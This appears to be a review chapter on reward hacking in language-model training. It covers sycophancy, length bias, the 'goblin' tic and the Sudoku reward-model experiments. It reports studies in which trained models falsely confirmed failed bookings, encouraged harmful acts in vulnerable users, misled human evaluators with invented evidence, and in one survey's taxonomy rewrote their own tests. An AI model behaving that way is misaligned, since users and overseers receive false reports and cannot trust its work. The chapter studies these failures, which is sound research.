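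Agreement is often the right response, so a study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will exaggerate the problem. To avoid this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid. They applied this check to three sets of human choices: HH-RLHF, votes by users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which covers annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

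| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People's preference for agreement was modest overall and often appropriate. The worrying result is from Chatbot Arena, where users favoured answers that supported their invalid moral claims or mistaken views of a conflict (23.4). Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred answers that agreed less. The preference therefore seems to depend a great deal on who judges an answer and in what role, although the three datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

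Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that a person who writes a prompt containing a misconception and then rates the answers will tend to prefer the answer that matches their own belief. An independent annotator may not share the misconception. The researchers did not test this conjecture, but it is relevant to thumbs ratings in ChatGPT, where users rate answers to their own prompts.

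They also showed why counting how often people choose agreement is not enough to predict the reward. If $P$ is the probability that annotators prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correction, an ideal reward model of the usual kind will favour agreement on average when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P}{1-P}\right] > 0$$

with the average taken over pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine mediocre corrections 60% of the time each, and an excellent correction only 1% of the time. The logarithms are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, which gives an average of about −0.09. The reward model would then score corrections slightly higher on average, even though agreement won most of the pairings.

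Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions with added pressure from the user, such as a wrong suggested answer. They generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt and scored them with the models. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

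Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to people's preferences, not to a failure of reward modelling. Their scores cannot establish this, because they did not ask people to choose between the answers that were scored. The GPT-4o case supports their view more directly, since the A/B test recorded actual users' reactions. The case resembles Ziegler and colleagues' copying summariser, whose reward model had predicted the annotators' choices well. The feedback probably measured immediate approval fairly accurately, and OpenAI gave that approval too much influence.

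Replacing people with a language-model judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude wrote that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO using such instructions for 20 values, and comparison models using instructions that favoured the opposite of each value.

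After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the comparison models and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 points at step 1,000. This is still a small gap, and the researchers selected values likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, inappropriate agreement sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

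An assistant's memory can add to sycophancy without any change to the reward. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a paragraph about the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI also found that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Some of the flattery in April 2025 may have come from stored information about users.

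### Longer answers

Raters also tend to like longer answers, and reward models can exaggerate the importance of length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used PPO to train seven-billion-parameter models on three public preference datasets, and answers became longer with all three. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by users' votes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences.

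To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on an answer's length $\ell$ and a target length $L$:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

With a target of 156 tokens, for example, an answer of 117 tokens earns 0.75, whatever it contains. Language models acting as annotators compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's.

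| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training on the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is a rough estimate, because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%, so most of the gain in reward still came from writing longer answers.

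The win rates are harder to interpret, since the simulated annotators may themselves favour long answers. But length cannot fully explain them. On WebGPT, the model trained on the length-only reward won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% with an average of 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to add detail instead. Their experiment shows that the models gained little from the learned rewards that they could not have gained from a simple length target, but it does not show that the answers got worse.

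Removing the length bias from the reward model was difficult. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that annotators chose longer answers no more often than shorter ones, the correlation fell to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Apparently, it had mostly learned from this dataset to give longer answers higher scores. On RLCD, balancing the data only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

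Changes to the reinforcement learning only partly worked. Tripling the weight of the KL penalty, rescaling the reward or omitting long outputs from the updates kept WebGPT answers to 120–128 tokens, but each change also lowered the final reward. A direct penalty on length stopped the reward from rising at all on two of the three datasets.

### Ratings from users who are easy to mislead

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated how training on users' ratings might affect a model. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on its best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated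 model and repeated the process. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label of good or bad for each output, so it suits thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

In one setting, the assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error. Users could not see the error and gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told an assistant acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The assistant learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

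Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with a population in which only 2% did. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving the others appropriate advice. The input included a description of the user, so the model could earn high ratings from the vulnerable users without lowering its ratings from the rest. The same happened when the description distinguished the two groups by something other than gullibility.

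Standard tests were poor at detecting this. The researchers gave their models Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the trained model scored no worse than the starting model. An average over all users can also hide a fault confined to a small group. A/B tests like OpenAI's could therefore miss such a fault, although nobody has shown that GPT-4o singled out particular users.

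Two remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting it led to a different kind of deception. The assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

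The false booking confirmations are clear reward hacking, because users rated the assistant sincerely but based on what they could see. A third setting comes closer to tampering. The assistant persuaded hesitant users to try something harmful, and the simulation was designed so that they enjoyed it and then gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic. Their results show what training can do when some users reward harmful answers, but don't establish how many real users would.

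### The Nerdy personality and its goblins

A reward can also cause problems by encouraging an assistant to overuse an otherwise harmless mannerism. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) points out that an assistant can repeat a stock phrase while rejecting a user's false claim, so researchers need to measure verbal tics and sycophancy separately.

OpenAI noticed such a tic in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for expressions it used often. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. The post does not give the words' earlier frequency, and the increase did not seem alarming at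 the time.

The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4. Many of the mentions of goblins appeared in answers to users who had selected Nerdy, one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Its system prompt asked for a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

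The system prompt could have explained some of this difference, so OpenAI also examined the reward used to train the personality. With help from its coding agent, Codex, it compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, outputs with those words scored higher on the Nerdy reward.

This is good evidence that training reinforced the words, but weaker evidence that the reward favoured the words themselves, because answers with goblins may also have been wittier in other ways. Replacing each goblin with another image and rescoring the text would help to settle this, but OpenAI reported no such test. It also did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the reward difference. The distinction may matter little for training, since a policy-gradient update reinforces every word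 in a high-scoring answer.

OpenAI acknowledged that a single "little goblin" can be charming. The problem was repetition across millions of conversations. A reward that scores one answer at a time cannot detect this repetition, because it scores the thousandth goblin the same way as the first. The same limitation allowed Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi's negotiating agent to earn a high score with only five different messages. OpenAI gave no ratings of answer quality, so the only evidence that the habit made ChatGPT worse is complaints and the company's own judgement.

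### How the goblins spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model received the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the prompt during training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, though the rates themselves may have differed greatly. If mentions tripled from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt, for instance, they might have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06% of answers without it.

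OpenAI inferred that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. The parallel rise fits this explanation, but another part of training could have raised both rates. A run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two possibilities, but OpenAI did not report one.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of transfer in small models. They used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, with example answers that always contained the word "goblin". They trained each model with one system prompt and then tested it with others. After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins almost as often with other prompts (50.5% of answers) as with that one (60.1%).

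Training with a more distinctive prompt tended to confine the goblin mentions to that prompt. After training with "Playful Mentor", which sounds much like Nerdy, the mention rate was 61.9 points higher with that prompt than with others. That seems to count against OpenAI's explanation, but the model's earlier training also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it again with a specific prompt. The average gap between prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. This was partly because the model already mentioned goblins with every prompt, but the second round also raised the rate about equally across prompts.

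The experiment is relevant because OpenAI thinks that goblins entered its general training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised training. If the Nerdy reward made goblins more common in those outputs, the next model would learn the habit by imitation, even without the reward. It would then produce more goblins during its own reinforcement learning, and some of those outputs could also become training examples.

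OpenAI searched the supervised training data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI inferred that the examples came from rewarded outputs and that they strengthened the habit. It published neither a count of the examples nor a comparison with a model trained without them.

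OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. This reduced mentions of goblins and other creatures in GPT-5.4's answers, but it could not remove a habit the model had already learned. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of the data.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This is the strongest sign that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It is also what one would expect if the model had learned the words from its supervised data.

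Employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction, which appeared twice, was never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". It suppressed the words without changing what the model had learned, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction and restore the goblin references.

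## How a reward comes to favour bad text

The goblins in ChatGPT's replies were a mild nuisance, while the hotel review that BLEURT scored highly made a translation model useless. In both cases the reward gave high scores to text that readers did not want. The table lists the main cases in which researchers identified the pattern a policy exploited.

| Researchers | Reward | Exploited pattern | What exposed it |
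|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | ROUGE-L | Broken-off sentences | Readability ratings |
| Pang and colleagues | Classifier for error-free words | Ellipses, "conduct" | BLEU, reading the output |
| Pang and colleagues | BLEURT | Repetition in long translations | Counts of repeated phrases |
| Yan and colleagues | BLEURT | One hotel review for any source text | BLEU, counts of identical outputs |
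| He and colleagues | COMET-QE-DA | Wrong language or length | BLEURT, reading the output |
| Liu and colleagues | MetricX | Wrong language, copied source text | Language identification, spBLEU |
| Pang and colleagues | Entailment classifier | Summaries of at most two tokens | Output length |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Reward model | Copied sentences | The researchers' own reading |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reward model | Garbled slang, pleas for help | Annotators' comparisons |
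| Lewis and colleagues | Points won from a simulated partner | The same demand every turn | Negotiations with people |
| Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi | Check for requested information | Strings of placeholders | BLEU, perplexity |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | False booking confirmations | The booking tool's error messages |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o) | User ratings, among others | Flattery | Expert testers, public use |
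| OpenAI (Nerdy) | Score for a playful personality | Goblins | Word counts |

Many of the measures in the last column are easy to compute, but someone had to know what to count. A fall in another automatic score is not enough by itself to show reward hacking. When Shu and colleagues trained on BLEURT, BLEU fell by eight points for Japanese–English, yet raters found the translations no worse. Google's BLEU-trained system is not in the table because Wu and colleagues found no specific fault that training had made more common.

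### Three Sudoku experiments

Pang and colleagues described three ways in which a reward learned from human labels can come to favour bad text. Annotators may mislabel a whole group of examples in the same way. A feature unrelated to quality may happen to be more common in the good examples. Or the data may contain nothing like the text that the policy later writes. These causes are hard to separate in real text, so the researchers reproduced each one in a Sudoku task, where a program can check every answer.

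A valid Sudoku is a 9×9 grid in which no row, column or marked 3×3 block contains the same digit twice. The policy received the first 36 to 80 digits of a valid grid, read row by row, and had to write the rest. The reward was a small neural classifier's estimate of the probability that the completed grid was valid.

| Fault in the classifier's training data | Grids in the data | Classifier's test accuracy | Average reward | Valid grids from the policy |
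|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mislabelled grids | 1,000,000 | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Accidental correlation | 400,000 | 99.9% | 0.96 | 7% |
| Only grids ending in 1 | 400,000 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

(The last two figures for the accidental correlation cover the first 1,500 training steps.)

In the experiment on mislabelling, half of the million grids were labelled "valid", but 500 of those were invalid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The design imitates annotators who consistently misjudge texts on a rare topic. When the researchers gave the classifier 1,000 other invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted all of them. Soon after reinforcement learning began, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. The noise ruined reinforcement learning but did limited damage to imitation, since a model trained by maximum likelihood on the same "valid" grids,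 including the 500 bad ones, completed 74.7% correctly.

In the experiment on accidental correlation, all the labels were correct. But 99.9% of the grids labelled invalid repeated a digit in the bottom row (the last nine digits), so the classifier could classify almost perfectly by checking only that row. The policy soon wrote bottom rows without repeats in 133,283 of 146,336 grids, but 92.8% of those grids were invalid because of mistakes elsewhere. These invalid grids earned an average reward of 0.983, only slightly less than the 0.999 for valid grids.

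In the remaining experiment, every grid in the data ended in 1. The classifier accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, and 659 of 1,000 ending in another digit. The data did not determine how it should score grids ending in other digits, and it happened to score most of them highly.

The real cases fit these faults less neatly. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators, who favoured copied summaries because copying was easy to check, come closest to systematic mislabelling. The ellipses are an accidental correlation, since experts had accepted nearly all the ellipses they saw. BLEURT's training data contained almost no looping translations, so its scores for them resemble the classifier's scores for grids ending in 2 to 9. The Sudoku networks were tiny, and Pang and colleagues chose the KL penalty weight that gave the highest reward. Their experiments show that each fault can ruin a policy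 but do not measure how often it does.

### Why test accuracy gives little protection

All three classifiers would have passed an ordinary test. Test accuracy measures how often a scorer is wrong on a fixed collection of texts, but the policy can change how often each kind of text occurs. Let $S$ be the set of bad outputs that the scorer accepts, and let $D(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ in the test data. If the scorer's error rate on the test is $\varepsilon$, then $S$ makes up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test data. Its share of the policy's output is

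$$p_\theta(S) = \sum_{y \in S} D(y)\,\frac{p_\theta(y)}{D(y)} \;\le\; \varepsilon \,\max_{y \in S} \frac{p_\theta(y)}{D(y)}$$

With an error rate of 0.7%, the bound is 0.7% only if the policy writes none of the misjudged outputs more often than they occur in the test data. If it writes some of them 100 times as often, the bound rises to 70%. Grids ending in 7 went from 0.05% of the classifier's data to about 85% of the policy's output, a 1,700-fold increase. For text that never occurs in the test data, the ratio of the two frequencies is infinite, so the test gives no guarantee.

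Test accuracy is misleading in two further ways. It treats rejecting good text and accepting bad text as equal errors, although only the second rewards the policy for bad text. The test data may also share the faults of the training data. Pang and colleagues drew their test and training grids from the same collection, so accepting a mislabelled grid ending in 7 counted as correct in the test.

A reward model's accuracy still partly predicts how well a policy optimised against it will do. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. The researchers compared each proxy's accuracy with the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved when optimised against it. The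 rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. The paper calls this relationship weak, which seems too harsh, but proxies of similar accuracy produced policies quite different in quality. The most predictive accuracy test also depended on the optimisation method. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three other studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models.

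### Scores that omit part of the goal

A score can also favour bad text when it measures accurately but covers only part of what people want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner when clean. Suppose the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. A set of clean rooms that scores higher than another must then include at least one more of these two rooms. The other set can make up for that only with the kitchen, so the owner never prefers it. Omitting the kitchen is therefore harmless as long as the robot does not choose between sets of rooms at random. If the reward counts only the attic, however, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer.

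Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a reward can safely leave things out if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. Text rewards often fail this test. For example, MetricX does not measure whether a translation is in the requested language, but a reader who needs Chinese cannot use a Korean translation, however good it is.

When a reward leaves out something that matters, more labels of the same kind cannot fix it, as the two-token summaries illustrate. Pang and colleagues attribute the garbled English of Lewis and colleagues' negotiating bots to gaps in the reward's training data, but they seem to have misclassified this case. The reward was the points from the final deal, so it had no training data and did not depend on how the messages were worded.

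### Judges who are misled

All the routes described so far leave a way out, because a careful reader can recognise the bad text. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training can also make errors harder for people to notice. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO on two rewards, one from a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and the other from a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a model wrote short programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the study's evaluators, who usually wrote only two or three simple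 tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs, without telling them whether each output came from before or after training. Readers had three minutes for each question, and students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

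| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained model's outputs as on those from before training.

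In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

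Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, but used a newer language model that reasoned before answering and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the full passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance while the reward still rose. They do not count this as reward hacking because accuracy did not fall, but Pang and colleagues would, since their definition includes stalled quality. The missing information therefore explains why the model did not learn to answer correctly, but does not fully explain why accuracy fell slightly when they repeated the original experiment.

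Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real judges often cannot check long sources. This fairly describes the evaluators, who could read perhaps a fifth of a passage in three minutes, but Wen and colleagues' paper had presented the training as standard practice. Their study is good evidence that a model can become more persuasive when neither it nor its judge has the information needed to be right, but much weaker evidence about ordinary training on human preferences.

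The labels on the 500 mislabelled grids were set before training, and a careful check would have corrected them. A policy that learns to persuade its judges, however, can cause new errors in judgements collected later. As with Ziegler and colleagues' copying summariser, more ratings from the same people will not reveal the fault. Revealing it requires other evidence, such as a full set of program tests or judgements from readers with unlimited time.

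### A classification by what the policy exploits

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April 2026, groups cases by what the policy exploits, whereas Pang and colleagues group them by how the fault arose. The survey distinguishes four levels:

- Surface features that tend to accompany high scores, such as length, politeness or agreement with the user.
- Shortcuts in the content, such as a correct answer with invented reasoning, which a score based only on the answer cannot detect.
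- Weaknesses of the judge, such as a reward model's blind spots.
- The surroundings, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests that measure its success.

According to the survey, all four result from a loss of information. A reward compresses many qualities into one number, so a sound argument and an invented one can receive the same score. This describes omissions well but applies less neatly to the mislabelled Sudokus. A single number could have expressed whether a grid was valid, but the labels were wrong.

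The survey presents the levels as a progression in which more capable models start to treat the judge as something to manipulate. The translation cases do not fit that progression. The hotel review exploited a blind spot in BLEURT, which would put it at the level of the judge, but an ordinary translation model produced it without needing to represent BLEURT. The levels are therefore more useful for describing outputs than for inferring how sophisticated a model is.

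### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse and colleagues asked whether any imperfect reward could rule these failures out. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected score under one and lowers it under the other, and unhackable otherwise. Their main theorem is that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

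The condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose there are three possible translations of a sentence, and a proxy ranks them correctly but spaces them differently from their true quality:

| Translation | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 2 | 1 |
| Good | 3 | 3 |

A policy that always writes the fair translation has an average quality of 2 and an average reward of 1. A policy that writes the good translation half the time and the bad one half the time averages 1.5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the reward but lowers the quality, so the proxy is hackable even though it ranks all three translations correctly. For a single prompt, a proxy avoids this only if it is constant or has the form $aQ(y) + b$ with $a > 0$, where $Q(y)$ is the true quality.

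The theorem still holds when restricted to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. In the example, a policy that writes the good translation 90% of the time and the fair one 10% has a quality of 2.90 and a reward of 2.80. A policy that writes the good one 94% of the time and the bad one 6% has a quality and a reward of 2.82. The reward again rises while quality falls, but only by 0.08. The theorem proves that a loss is possible, not that it is large. A policy that fully maximised the proxy in this example would always write the good translation.

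Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend checking any policy trained on one before using it. The theorem supports that advice, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether BLEURT is a safer reward than COMET, since both are hackable.

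*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that is easier to apply. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the outputs of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

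For text, the natural base policy is the starting model. Paulus and colleagues' summariser, whose only reward was ROUGE, would then count as a case of reward hacking if readability is the true reward. A policy past its peak quality would not count as long as it remained better than the starting model, even if further training was steadily making it worse.

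## Why REINFORCE-style training magnifies reward errors

In the Sudoku experiment, a few mislabelled grids ruined the policy but did much less harm to a supervised model. This is partly because REINFORCE makes its largest updates to outputs that the policy already produces often, so a pattern that earns slightly too much reward grows faster as it becomes more common.

### The push on a single token

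Before a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it computes a number for each one, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $\theta_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

Raising one token's logit makes that token more probable and all the others less so. If the policy samples token $k$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logit of token $i$ is

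$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial \theta_i} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_i & \text{if } k = i \\ -p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

REINFORCE multiplies this gradient by the reward $r_k$. Averaging over all the tokens that the policy might sample gives the expected push on token $i$'s logit:

$$\sum_k p_k\, r_k\, \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i r_i - p_i \sum_k p_k r_k = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

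where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. A baseline doesn't change this expected push.

The push therefore depends on how common a token already is as well as on how well it scores. Suppose that the policy has three options and an average reward of 0.514:

| Token | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual choice | 0.90 | 0.5 | −0.014 | −0.0126 |
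| Slightly better | 0.09 | 0.6 | +0.086 | +0.0077 |
| Excellent | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.486 | +0.0049 |

The excellent token's reward exceeds the average by more than five times as much as the slightly better token's does, but it gets a smaller push because the policy seldom samples it. With enough training, the policy would still come to favour it, since the push on the slightly better token turns negative once the average reward passes 0.6, but developers may stop training long before then.

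The same formula shows how a habit feeds itself. Let $p$ be the share of outputs with some habit, such as an added ellipsis, and let $\delta$ be the extra reward those outputs earn. Treating the habit as a choice between two options, the push on its logit is $p(1-p)\delta$, which is tiny when the habit is rare and largest when half the outputs have it. With a learning rate $\eta$, each update raises the log-odds $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ by $2\eta\delta\, p(1-p)$. Going from $z_0$ to $z_1$ therefore takes about

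$$N = \frac{(z_1 + \sinh z_1) - (z_0 + \sinh z_0)}{\eta\delta}$$

updates. The next table uses invented values of 0.1 for both $\eta$ and $\delta$.

| Growth of the habit | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% of outputs | 45,000 |
| 1% to 10% | 4,700 |
| 10% to 50% | 660 |
| 50% to 90% | 660 |

A developer who inspected the outputs during the first 45,000 updates would hardly see the habit. He et al. observed a similar pattern in translation, where outputs in the wrong language were uncommon for much of training and then surged, although their method repeatedly selected the best of eight outputs instead of using REINFORCE. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such growth "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

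A habit's starting frequency can matter more than how much the scorer overrates it ($\delta$). Doubling $\delta$ halves the time the habit takes to reach 90% of outputs, while starting at 1% instead of 0.1% cuts that time to about an eighth.

### One score for a whole text

When all the tokens in an output share one score, the expected push on a token becomes

$$p_i\,(\bar R_i - \bar R)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average score of all outputs that begin with the same preceding text, and $\bar R_i$ is the average for those that continue with token $i$.

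With enough samples, this assigns credit correctly. If a word doesn't affect the score, outputs with and without it score equally well on average, so the updates to its probability cancel out. But training a translation model rarely samples the same context more than a handful of times, as Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. Suppose a wrong word lowers a translation's score by 0.05, and differences in the rest of the sentence give the scores a standard deviation of 0.10. It would take about 32 translations with the word and 32 without it for the gap between the two averages to reach twice its standard error. With five samples, whether the wrong word gains or loses probability depends largely on chance.

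Scoring each token separately reduces this noise, but it cannot correct errors in the scores. Pang and colleagues used a classifier that scored each token on whether it was error-free, and the policy still learned to add ellipses.

### Peakiness and the constant reward

Supervised training leaves a translation model with most of its probability on a few tokens. Choshen and colleagues argued that REINFORCE would mainly sample those tokens and make them more probable, even when a less probable token was better. They called this the peakiness effect.

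"On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation" simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, using starting probabilities from a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the correct token, 1 for the other tokens among the ten most probable at the start, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the correct token the most probable one only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the number the paper estimated for real training. The average entropy of the distribution fell from 3 to about 0.001, which means that almost all the probability was on one token.

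They then trained a German–English model with a reward based on BLEU. When the starting model's first choice was wrong, the correct token was outside its top three about half the time. Training moved some correct tokens into first place, mostly from second, but changed the other top ranks little. Average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73.

When Choshen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, BLEU rose to 30.72. A constant reward contains no information about which translations are better, so this gain could not have come from rewarding translations with higher BLEU scores. They suspected that peakiness accounted for part of it, and cited earlier work on language models in which simply making the distribution peakier matched the gains from a more elaborate training method.

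A constant reward can still change the policy, even though the expected push $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$ is zero, because individual updates are not zero. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.9. Sampling it gives its logit a push of +0.1, and sampling any other token gives that same logit a push of −0.9. These pushes average out to zero, but a run of five samples has a 59% chance of containing only upward ones. After such a run, the token is even more probable, so the policy is less likely to sample another token and reverse the increase. A baseline equal to the constant reward would prevent this by making every update zero.

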